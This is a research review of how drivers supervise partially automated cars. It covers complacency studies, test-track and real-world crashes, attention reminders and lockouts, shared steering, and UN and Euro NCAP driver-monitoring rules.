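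The test measures how busy a driver is but not what is keeping her busy, so someone puzzling over the dashboard would also answer the buzzer slowly. Strayer and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found that neither automation nor practice affected it. That is weak evidence against a change, because the recordings could easily distinguish closed eyes from driving but showed few differences between kinds of driving. A researcher sat in the car during the tests, which probably kept everyone more attentive than usual.

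Even so, a decline limited to the easy road suggests that drivers were saving effort where they thought it was safe. This fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that the drivers used automation less in poor conditions. In the surveys, the drivers also reported growing more comfortable letting their minds wander.

Paying less attention when the road looks easy works only if dangerous situations look difficult. A driver who watches carefully in the mountains and relaxes on a straight, dry motorway is still unprepared for a stopped vehicle just over a crest. The survey answers and response times also don't show whether such a driver knows that the car can fail to detect a stopped vehicle.

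### Why steady performance reduces checking

Drivers may check a system less when it performs consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people who flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, that share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

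After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The constant condition included poor automation as well as good, so good performance alone doesn't explain the effect. Perhaps people who see the same performance throughout come to expect it and turn to other work, whereas people who have just seen the machine get worse may have a reason to keep checking.

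The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice cannot overcome it.

Volvo's June 2017 update allows a rough test on the road of the same idea, that visible lapses keep people alert. Before the update, Pilot Assist regularly stopped steering in places it could not handle, and afterwards it rarely did. As the idea predicts, group A was less distracted with Pilot Assist than groups B and C in both halves of the month. But the gap between A and B was small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, and group C differed in too many other ways to be good evidence.

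### Cars that monitor the driver's eyes

The cars in these field studies date from 2017 to 2019, and most of them checked only the driver's grip on the wheel. A later United Nations regulation requires newly approved systems to monitor where the driver is looking. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring in a simulator in Munich. Twenty-two people drove the same 25-minute city commute five times over 9 to 13 days. The car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period.

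The drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this did not change significantly over the five drives. But they came to spend less of that time looking at the instrument panel, which showed whether the automation was on, and probably more of it looking elsewhere, perhaps at the phone or tablet within reach.

Participants' individual looks away from the road also seemed to get longer over the first four drives. Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically, and the looks became shorter again in the fifth drive, perhaps because participants expected something to happen in the last session. If the lengthening is real, it matters for safety even though the total time spent looking away stayed the same. A driver who looks away for four seconds at 50 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres without seeing the road, whereas one who takes four one-second looks can check the road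 in between.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Gershon, Haus and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot learned, over a month on real roads, when they could do other things without triggering its safeguards. Limits on looking away may therefore change how drivers divide up their inattention without reducing it.

Nkusi and colleagues then ran the same five drives with 23 other people, but this time the car prompted them to take over five times per drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain. These drivers looked at the instrument panel more than the first group did, which would fit Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that variable performance keeps people checking. But some of the extra looks may have been at the takeover messages, and both groups spent about the same total time looking away. The second group also trusted the car less before its first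 drive, so the takeovers cannot explain all of the difference between the groups.

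## What happens when the system first fails

A failure can correct a driver's over-trust, but only if she gets through it safely, and watching the road may not be enough to ensure that. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes in a car that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly, the drivers approached an obstacle that the car did nothing to avoid. Of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, 21 crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

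### The cut-out test

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure for these 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 and followed another car along a rural test road near Gothenburg at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The supposed automation performed so well because a safety driver in the back seat was secretly controlling the car.

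The researchers told the drivers to supervise throughout and to step in whenever necessary. They said the system could not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. Sixteen drivers got these instructions in writing, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training. During the drive, a researcher watched each driver's face on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated looks away from the road. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

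The obstacle was either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. It first came into view over a crest, 206 metres and about 11 seconds ahead, but the lead car hid it again about three seconds later. When the obstacle was 60 metres and three seconds away, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed it. The automated car kept going without braking or giving a warning.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. The type of obstacle also made little difference. Eight of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car crashed, as did 13 of the 46 who met the bag. This comparison is useful because a driver might think a bag is safe to run over, but is less likely to think that about a car.

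Nor were the drivers looking elsewhere. All but one kept their eyes on the road for the whole of the last two seconds.

### Why drivers waited

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which a driver sees the hazard but wrongly assumes that the car will deal with it. In interviews that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had not realised, or had realised too late, that they needed to act themselves.

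The videos show when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel and steered. Pipkorn and colleagues compared these times between drivers who reported high trust that the car could handle the obstacle and drivers who reported low trust. They left out four drivers whose trust was in the middle. The times below are medians, in seconds before the car reached the obstacle.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
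|---|---|---|
| Looked surprised | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Put hands on the wheel, if they were off it | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Began to steer | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Used the brake | 1 driver | 4 drivers |
| Crashed | 21 drivers | 0 drivers |

The high-trust drivers noticed that something was wrong no later than the low-trust drivers but were slower to act. Both groups typically looked surprised about four seconds before the lead car swerved, but the high-trust drivers began steering 0.8 seconds later, by which time the car was 16 metres closer to the obstacle. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Everyone who avoided the obstacle was already steering a second before reaching it.

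Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge danger partly by how quickly an object grows in their view. A driver who expects the car to brake waits until the object looks larger before she acts. But most of the growth comes late. At constant speed, an object three seconds away looks twice as large after 1.5 seconds and four times as large after another 0.75 seconds, when only 0.75 seconds remain before impact.

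They cite a simulator experiment that fits this explanation. When the car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control (ACC) failed without warning, drivers using ACC braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which does not slow for other traffic.

But expecting the car to act can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Those who crashed tended to look surprised later than those who avoided it. This difference could be due to chance, since it missed the strict significance threshold that Pipkorn and colleagues set to account for several comparisons.

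### When drivers rated their trust

Only high-trust drivers crashed, but this may not mean that trust led to the crashes, because drivers rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the event after it had happened. Someone who had just hit an inflatable car without steering might explain it by deciding that she had trusted the automation, while someone who had swerved in time might conclude that she had never trusted it. A crash could also have lowered a driver's rating, which would have hidden a link between trust and crashing.

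Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes. The rating also measures nearly the same thing as the interview question about whether drivers expected the car to act, so the two answers are not independent evidence. Körber, Baseler and Bengler provide better evidence that trust itself matters. In an experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, they manipulated drivers' trust and found more collisions when it was high.

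The ratings also can't show that the 30 minutes of good driving created the trust. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that all the participants were Volvo employees. None worked on automated driving, but they may have arrived with a high opinion of the company's cars. The drive gave them little reason to be so confident, because by the rule of three, half an hour without a failure rules out only failure rates above six an hour.

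### What drivers did before the event

Hindsight cannot affect where a driver looked during the preceding half hour. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing. Some drivers looked at the road ahead too little. Others concentrated their gaze heavily on the centre of the road, perhaps because they were thinking about something else. The third pattern was a slow response to attention reminders.

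The most common of these patterns, looking too little at the road, applied to 70% of the drivers who crashed. An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying who would crash. It still needs testing on other drivers, because with so few crashes an algorithm can easily pick up peculiarities of the drivers it was developed on.

Many of the drivers who crashed had been watching the road less, so a false belief about the car may not fully explain their crashes. Their trust and inattention may have reinforced each other, as in Lee and See's loop. A reminder that brought their eyes back to the road just before the obstacle appeared did not necessarily change what they expected the car to do.

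A brief loss of attention may matter less than a habit of not watching. Louw (2016) put 75 people in a simulated Level 2 car and used fog or an extra task to make it harder for some of them to follow the traffic. This changed where they first looked when asked to attend to a developing event, but the differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed. Drivers also changed where they looked as the events were repeated, so later events in such an experiment are weaker evidence of how people respond to a first failure.

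### The same obstacle with other systems

Many drivers might have hit the obstacle in any car because it was so hard to avoid. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza tested this in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (2022) by staging the same event with the inflatable car and 48 other Volvo employees. Fifteen drove for 30 minutes with ACC, so they had to steer. The other 33 had a simulated Level 3 system and could read or use a phone until they received a takeover request, either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

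| System | Driver's role | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | Supervise, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Partial automation | Supervise, hands off allowed | 46 | 12 |
| ACC | Steer and supervise | 15 | 0 |
| Level 3 with a takeover request | Take over when asked | 33 | 0 |

All the ACC drivers avoided the inflatable car, but eight of the 30 drivers who encountered it with partial automation hit it. If the risk had been the same in both groups, the chance of all eight crashes happening with partial automation would be about 3%. This is fairly good evidence that having to steer helps, though the two groups were tested in separate experiments and received different instructions.

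The Level 3 drivers had been paying far less attention. When the takeover request came, 17 of the 33 were looking at something like a tablet or phone, and none had their hands on the wheel. They took four to five seconds on average to switch the automation off, but they all steered around the obstacle in time. In this situation, a clear instruction to take over helped drivers more than having supervised the car for half an hour. But a Level 2 car cannot always give that instruction, because it may not recognise the obstacle.

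ACC is also not the same as manual driving, since the car still controls the speed. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, included a true manual baseline. Seventeen people drove through a roadworks zone once in the manual baseline, once after a short period of automation and once after a longer one. They performed about equally well each time and hit no cones. But they received a takeover request five to six seconds before the zone came into view, and the zone was the same all three times, so the result is only weak evidence of how people handle a first failure that comes without warning.

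*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers responded later to three hazards when using hands-off partial automation than when driving manually. They also had less time to spare before a collision. Most drivers acted in anticipation of the hazards when driving manually.

### From the test track to the road

A staged failure measures how often drivers crash once the car has failed, but the crash rate on real roads also depends on how often the car fails. If a car met an obstacle it couldn't handle once every 10,000 hours, and drivers then crashed 28% of the time, as they did on the test track, there would be about one crash every 36,000 hours. A low crash rate, even across a large fleet, therefore doesn't show that drivers handle failures well.

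The 28% figure may be too high for real roads, since the drivers may have felt safe on a track with no other traffic and two members of the research team in the car. It could also be too low, because the drivers had just been briefed on the system's limits and were reminded of them throughout, whereas an owner might have driven for months without trouble and barely remember the manual. The difference between systems is probably more reliable than the exact percentage, because most of these conditions were similar in both experiments.

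Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from staged takeovers. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue that most simulator research of this kind bears little resemblance to real automated driving. Test-track studies avoid part of this problem, because people feel a real car move and see a real object ahead. The cut-out is also realistic, since one preceded each of the two fatal crashes described below.

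### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs two crashes from early 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. Both happened at night, when the vehicle ahead swerved around a stationary car and the Ford hit the stationary car at more than 70 miles an hour. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in either crash.

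In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford travelled 167 metres in the last five seconds before the crash. Its camera recorded that its driver looked ahead three times in those seconds, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds, and otherwise looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Afterwards he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

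His crash therefore differs from those on the test track, where drivers watched the obstacle approach. The NTSB concluded that he relied too much on the automation and so became distracted, probably by the navigation system. This describes his behaviour well, but the recordings cannot show what he believed the car would do.

He would have struggled to learn this limit from experience. Above 65 miles an hour, the Ford's ACC deliberately does not slow for stationary vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs. The owner's manual did not specifically describe this limit. A driver could watch the car slow behind moving traffic for thousands of miles without discovering it.

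The Philadelphia crash killed two people whose cars had stopped in the left lane of a motorway. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone, and was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB again named overreliance on the automation, but the many other causes make it hard to say how much the automation contributed.

*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that investigators also identified overreliance as a contributing factor in earlier Level 2 crashes. Such investigations establish that inattentive drivers do crash when partial automation fails to respond. But drunk and distracted people also hit stationary cars when driving manually, so the investigations don't establish whether partial automation makes inattentive drivers crash more often.

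Crashes are also hard to count. Manufacturers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to the US road safety agency NHTSA, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete, and in March 2026 it called for cars to record crash data and notify manufacturers automatically.

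### Insurance claims and crash rates

IIHS (2024) summarised studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW vehicles, including some by its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, showed no additional benefit. For BMW and Mini vehicles, the reduction was 13% with collision warning and emergency braking and 25% when adaptive cruise control was added, but partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction.

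Police records at first seemed more favourable. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, those that also had ACC had 54% fewer, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. The differences were greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. IIHS therefore suspects that other features of the cars or their drivers explain the reduction.

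None of these records include whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, so even a large effect is easy to miss. If a tenth of a car's crashes would normally happen on journeys where the driver uses partial automation, halving the risk on those journeys would reduce total crashes by only 5%, and doubling it would increase them by 10%. The lack of a clear benefit could also mean that steadier following distances prevented some crashes while inattentive drivers caused others. The vehicles were five to eleven years old by 2024, so newer systems may be safer, unless drivers watch them less because they perform better.

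## What alerts, lockouts and shared steering change

Carmakers try to keep drivers supervising with attention reminders, which alert drivers when the car infers they have stopped. Reminders can change what drivers do with their hands without restoring their attention. Over a month with Tesla's Autopilot, 14 new users let fewer reminders escalate, but they triggered more reminders and had their hands off the wheel for more of the time around them.

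### From sensor to lockout

A car cannot measure attention directly, so it measures signs that usually accompany it. A torque sensor in the steering measures turning force, a touch sensor detects contact with the wheel, and a camera tracks the driver's head or eyes. If these readings suggest that the driver isn't supervising, the car gives a reminder, which becomes more insistent if she doesn't respond. Some cars then slow down, and some also impose a lockout, which disables the automation for a set period or for the rest of the drive.

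The sensors that monitor a driver can be wrong about what the driver is doing. A torque sensor misses a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and registers a knee that turns the wheel as a hand. Cameras can stop working when the driver wears dark sunglasses or a hat, or has a hand at the top of the wheel. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which the European safety-rating body Euro NCAP uses to score new cars, allows this as long as the car tells the driver within ten seconds.

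A monitoring system can also track a driver's gaze accurately and still be wrong about whether the driver is paying attention. On Volvo's test track, 21 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, and a camera would probably have classed them as attentive. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving partial automation, acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving.

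A reminder that appears only on a screen will not reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. Designers often start with a mild reminder because a loud alert is annoying and might startle the driver into swerving or braking hard. But the mild stage takes time, and a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 470 metres in 15 seconds. If the car finally slows down in a motorway lane, it reduces the force of any collision ahead but may be hit from behind. A lockout stops the driver from using the automation, but she may not understand why it happened. The preprint of *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which many owners misunderstood lockouts, including some whose own cars had them.

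### A month with Autopilot's reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people, 12 of them men, who each used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. None had used partial automation before. They had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. The car had a camera facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot used the torque sensor instead to check that the driver was there. Drivers could also satisfy the check by pressing a stalk or turning a dial on the wheel.

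Autopilot's first reminder is silent. A small grey icon of two hands on a wheel appears on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver does nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turns red and a tone sounds, once and then twice. In the last stage the tone becomes continuous, the car slows, and Autopilot stays off for the rest of the drive. The system sometimes moves through these stages faster or skips some.

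The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. Of these, 98% ended at the silent stage, after three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Number of escalated reminders | Number of lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 38 | 9 |
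| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, the rate of first-stage reminders was 26% higher than in the first (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). The rate of escalated reminders was 64% lower, but the interval is wide (23% to 83%) because there were so few of these reminders.

Trained analysts also coded video from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. In first-stage episodes, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Drivers also let go about a second sooner after a reminder ended. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, eating or talking to a passenger, rose by nine percentage points.

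Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the reminders and found "windows of opportunity" to do other things. Earlier research they cite found that people develop an internal timer for reminders after fairly brief exposure. If the drivers had simply relaxed, they would have taken their hands off the wheel more often, but would probably also have let more reminders escalate.

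Some of the improvement may have come from drivers learning how the sensor works. In about half of the first-stage episodes, and two-thirds of the escalated ones, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began, and may have thought that was enough. Once drivers learned that they also had to nudge the wheel, they would let fewer reminders escalate without becoming any more or less attentive. But this cannot explain why drivers took their hands off the wheel more. The share of episodes that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth.

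The total duration of the reminders barely changed. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths gives about 16 minutes of reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. The drivers had replaced a few long episodes with many short ones. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Longer lapses carry a higher crash risk, but short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

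### What a reminder interrupts

Reminders did little to stop drivers from doing other things. Activities unrelated to driving took up 26% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 23% after it. For escalated reminders, which should have been much harder to ignore, the figures were 49% before and 47% after. Drivers stopped about two-thirds of all reminders by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, and another 14% by turning the dial, which they could do while reading a message.

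The silent reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time before it, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. They spent most of the lost time looking at the central screen, which is the car's only display. Looking at the screen for a few seconds may be worthwhile if it gets a driver who has stopped watching the road to start again, but many of these drivers had been looking ahead with a hand on the wheel.

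Over the month, where drivers looked changed less than what they did with their hands. In first-stage episodes, they spent nine percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders but eight points less looking at the screen, so their time looking at the road must have stayed about the same. Nkusi and colleagues saw a similar shift in gaze away from the instrument panel in their simulator. The Autopilot results are therefore stronger evidence of drivers steering less and doing other things more than of drivers no longer watching the road.

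The data also cover only the time around reminders, so they would not include a driver who looked at her phone for a minute while her hand pulled steadily on the wheel. Tesla updated the software repeatedly during the study, and there was no comparison group without reminders. Drivers' behavior may have changed partly because they were getting used to a new car.

### Lockouts

One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others for the remaining four. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues see as a sign that they deter misuse. That is plausible, but the fall mostly reflects one person's behaviour. All escalated reminders became rarer over the same weeks, so this driver may have learned from the tones and the slowdown, or just become quicker at nudging the wheel.

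A lockout also works even if the driver learns nothing from it, because it stops them from using the system again on that trip. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases only two seconds after losing it. If the car had slowed down without locking them out, they could have kept using Autopilot as before.

In eight of the nine lockout episodes where the video showed the driver's hands, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder began. These drivers may have been absorbed in a phone while resting a hand on the wheel, or may have believed that a resting hand was enough. A torque sensor cannot distinguish a driver like this from one with no hands on the wheel, so a lockout that relies on it may penalize the wrong drivers.

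Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could adapt their reminders to the driver's behavior. If a driver has recently triggered several reminders, or let one run for a long time, the car might give the next one sooner or escalate faster. This would make the timing harder to exploit, but they did not test the idea.

### Watching the eyes instead

Driver-facing cameras detect a distracted driver much sooner than systems that monitor only steering input. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), by the American motoring association AAA, compared two cars of each kind, with test drivers who looked away from the road on purpose. When they looked down, the cars with cameras alerted them 50 seconds sooner, according to Kazmierczak (2022), who presented the results for AAA. AAA reports that the cameras also forced drivers to focus on driving for about five times as large a share of the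 time. Test drivers could fool both kinds of system, but found the cameras harder to fool.

These figures measure how four cars responded to people who were trying to be distracted, not how owners behave after a month, when they have also had time to learn the camera's limits. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, drivers whose gaze was monitored did not look away less with practice.

There is some evidence that watching a driver's eyes can replace watching her hands. German studies described in *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* found that hands-off driving did not impair visual attention. On Volvo's test track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. A hand on the wheel may be a poor sign that the driver is ready to steer.

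### Shared steering

Shared steering, also called cooperative steering, can involve drivers by letting them steer a little without switching the automation off. A driver can move away from a lorry in the next lane, and the system resumes centring the car afterwards. In cars without it, the same movement turns off the steering assistance, and she may have to reactivate it.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow shared steering, whereas General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering when the driver steers. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of the make they owned. In one video the road was clear, in another the car passed a pickup and trailer whose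 wheels were touching the lane line, and in a third the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

For the clear road, owners with and without shared steering gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. Asked about passing the steady pickup, those with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel and 26% more likely to say they would steer towards one side of the lane. For the weaving pickup, they were 48% less likely and 29% more likely to give those answers.

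Mueller, who also led this survey, suggests that drivers may be less willing to intervene if they have to keep switching the system back on. Most owners thought their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so they probably weren't relying on an accurate understanding of the system. Owners whose cars didn't allow it may have got into the habit of leaving the wheel alone without knowing why.

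But the survey cannot show that shared steering caused the difference, because the owners chose their cars. Tesla and General Motors buyers may differ from Ford and Nissan buyers in age, in the roads they use or in how much they already trust automation. The systems also differ in their names, their reminders and how well they drive. With only two systems in each group, many such differences could explain the result, though hands-free driving alone is unlikely to, because each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel.

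The owners were also predicting their own behavior, after a video had drawn their attention to a hazard. On a real road, they would first have to notice it. A relative figure such as 48% also doesn't show how many drivers would act differently. If 20 in 100 owners would keep their hands off the wheel without shared steering, about ten in 100 would with it. If only two in 100 would without it, the number would fall to about one.

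A proper test would give drivers the same car, switch on shared steering for a random half of them, and film them all. The nearest evidence comes from Volvo's track, where all 15 drivers with adaptive cruise control avoided the inflatable car. But they had to steer the whole time, whereas a driver with shared steering can leave all the steering to the car.

### How well cars meet the safeguard standards

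In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of how well partial automation systems guard against misuse (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable system was Teammate, on the Lexus LS.

None of the 14 driver-assistance systems met all the requirements for monitoring the driver. To test them, engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. The Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera, and the BMW did not react when the engineers covered its camera lens.

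IIHS requires reminders to include two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. Four systems met all its requirements for reminders, but seven did not give two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car should slow down within 35 seconds, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Only Super Cruise did all of this, and three systems took no emergency action.

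Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems were also the three that stopped steering when the driver steered. A car can therefore have strict safeguards for a driver who ignores its alerts and still discourage one who wants to help steer. For each category, IIHS found at least one system that did well, and it concluded that the fixes were already available, some as simple software updates.

The ratings are based on a system's design, not its crash record. Both Ford systems met all the reminder requirements, and Ford's BlueCruise gave the driver in San Antonio a reminder eight seconds before the fatal crash. The Mustang Mach-E was rated poor overall, partly because its systems did not detect when the driver's hands were occupied.

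### The rules for monitoring drivers

UN rules now require cars to respond to an inattentive driver much sooner than before. The older Regulation 79 allowed a car to wait 15 seconds before its first reminder and 30 before it made a sound or vibrated, according to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*. Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The table shows the longest delays each regulation allows, in seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away from the road.

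| Rule | First reminder | Reminder must include sound or vibration | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, hands off | 15 | 30 | 60, automation switches off |
| Regulation 171, hands off | 5 | 15 | 25, car begins a controlled stop |
| Regulation 171, eyes off road | 5 | 8 | 18, car begins a controlled stop |

The car may let the driver keep their hands off the wheel for five more seconds if it can confirm that they are watching the road. The system must not reactivate for the rest of the drive if the driver's prolonged inattention has made it begin such a stop more than once. The regulation permits but does not require shared steering, in which the driver can make small corrections.

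Drivers could learn these limits too. Under Regulation 171, a driver who has looked away can count as attentive again after looking back for as little as 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must address repeated short looks away, but the regulation lets them choose how. If a manufacturer's method is weak, a driver may satisfy it by glancing up every four seconds, much as the Tesla drivers satisfied their cars' checks by nudging the steering wheel.

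Euro NCAP is stricter in some respects, though its ratings are not law. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives cars no points for hands-on monitoring if they detect hands only by steering-wheel torque. It gives extra points for a lockout after three visual distractions within 30 minutes. It also tests shared steering by moving the car sideways within its lane, as if to avoid a pothole. Most of the points for shared steering go to systems that keep assisting throughout and resume by themselves after a lane change.

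The Euro NCAP protocol also scores how capably a car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, then counts only the lower score. Better steering therefore doesn't raise the score of a car that monitors its driver badly. This rule follows from Bainbridge's argument that more reliable automation is harder to supervise, and it gives manufacturers a reason to improve assistance and driver engagement together. Euro NCAP still lets a car wait longer before warning a distracted driver when the automation is on, up to 4.5 seconds instead of three, as long as the car keeps the stricter timing in some demanding situations.

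Driver monitoring also counts for more in Euro NCAP's main safety rating. According to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*, the points available rose from two to 25 in 2026. A car with partial automation can earn these points only if it scores at least half marks for both driver monitoring and shared steering in the separate assisted-driving test.

The UN has meanwhile relaxed its rules on keeping hands on the wheel. In June 2026 its members adopted further amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), written after a UN working party endorsed the proposals in January 2026, says they allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The car must check that the driver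 is looking ahead. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the improved monitoring but worried that the changes would bring these systems too close to full automation.

ETSC, a European road safety group, objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The crashes on Volvo's track support this, although many of those drivers were wrong about what the car would do rather than distracted. Dropping the hands-on requirement may do little harm by itself, but it makes the car more dependent on a camera that cannot detect when a driver wrongly believes the car will brake.

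## Whether briefings and displays of limits correct drivers' trust

Information about the system's limits might correct a driver's belief that the car will brake for a stopped vehicle, which a camera cannot do. Carmakers can provide it before the drive, in a manual or briefing, or during the drive, on a display that shows how well the automation is working. Telling drivers about limits is not always enough. The 76 drivers on Volvo's test track had heard that the system could not handle some objects in its lane, and 21 of them still hit one.

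### Briefings before the first drive

An introduction can change how people supervise a car within minutes. Körber, Baseler and Bengler, in whose experiment drivers with higher trust had more collisions, changed trust with introductory information alone. Forty people received an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust, then drove a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway for 17 minutes. They encountered three traffic situations and did another task in between, as Level 3 permits. Taking over was optional in two of the situations, but in the other they had to take over to avoid an obstacle.

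The drivers whose introduction promoted trust looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at the other task, than the drivers whose introduction lowered trust. They took 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over and came 0.93 seconds closer to a collision. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the two groups were the same size, the chance of all six collisions falling in the first group by luck would be about 1%.

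The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether praise made drivers worse or warnings made them better. The researchers also report that the odds of taking over when it was optional were 3.65 to 5 times higher in the group with promoted trust. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because people who trust a car more would be expected to take over less often.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, separated the effect of the briefing from that of the car. At the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, they modified the steering of an Infiniti Q50 so that the car could either stay centred and manage most curves, or drift from one side of the lane to the other and need help in curves. The 96 drivers watched a training video and heard a matching explanation in the car. Half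 were told that they might have to intervene in rare circumstances, and half that they would probably have to intervene. For half of the drivers, the training did not match how the car performed.

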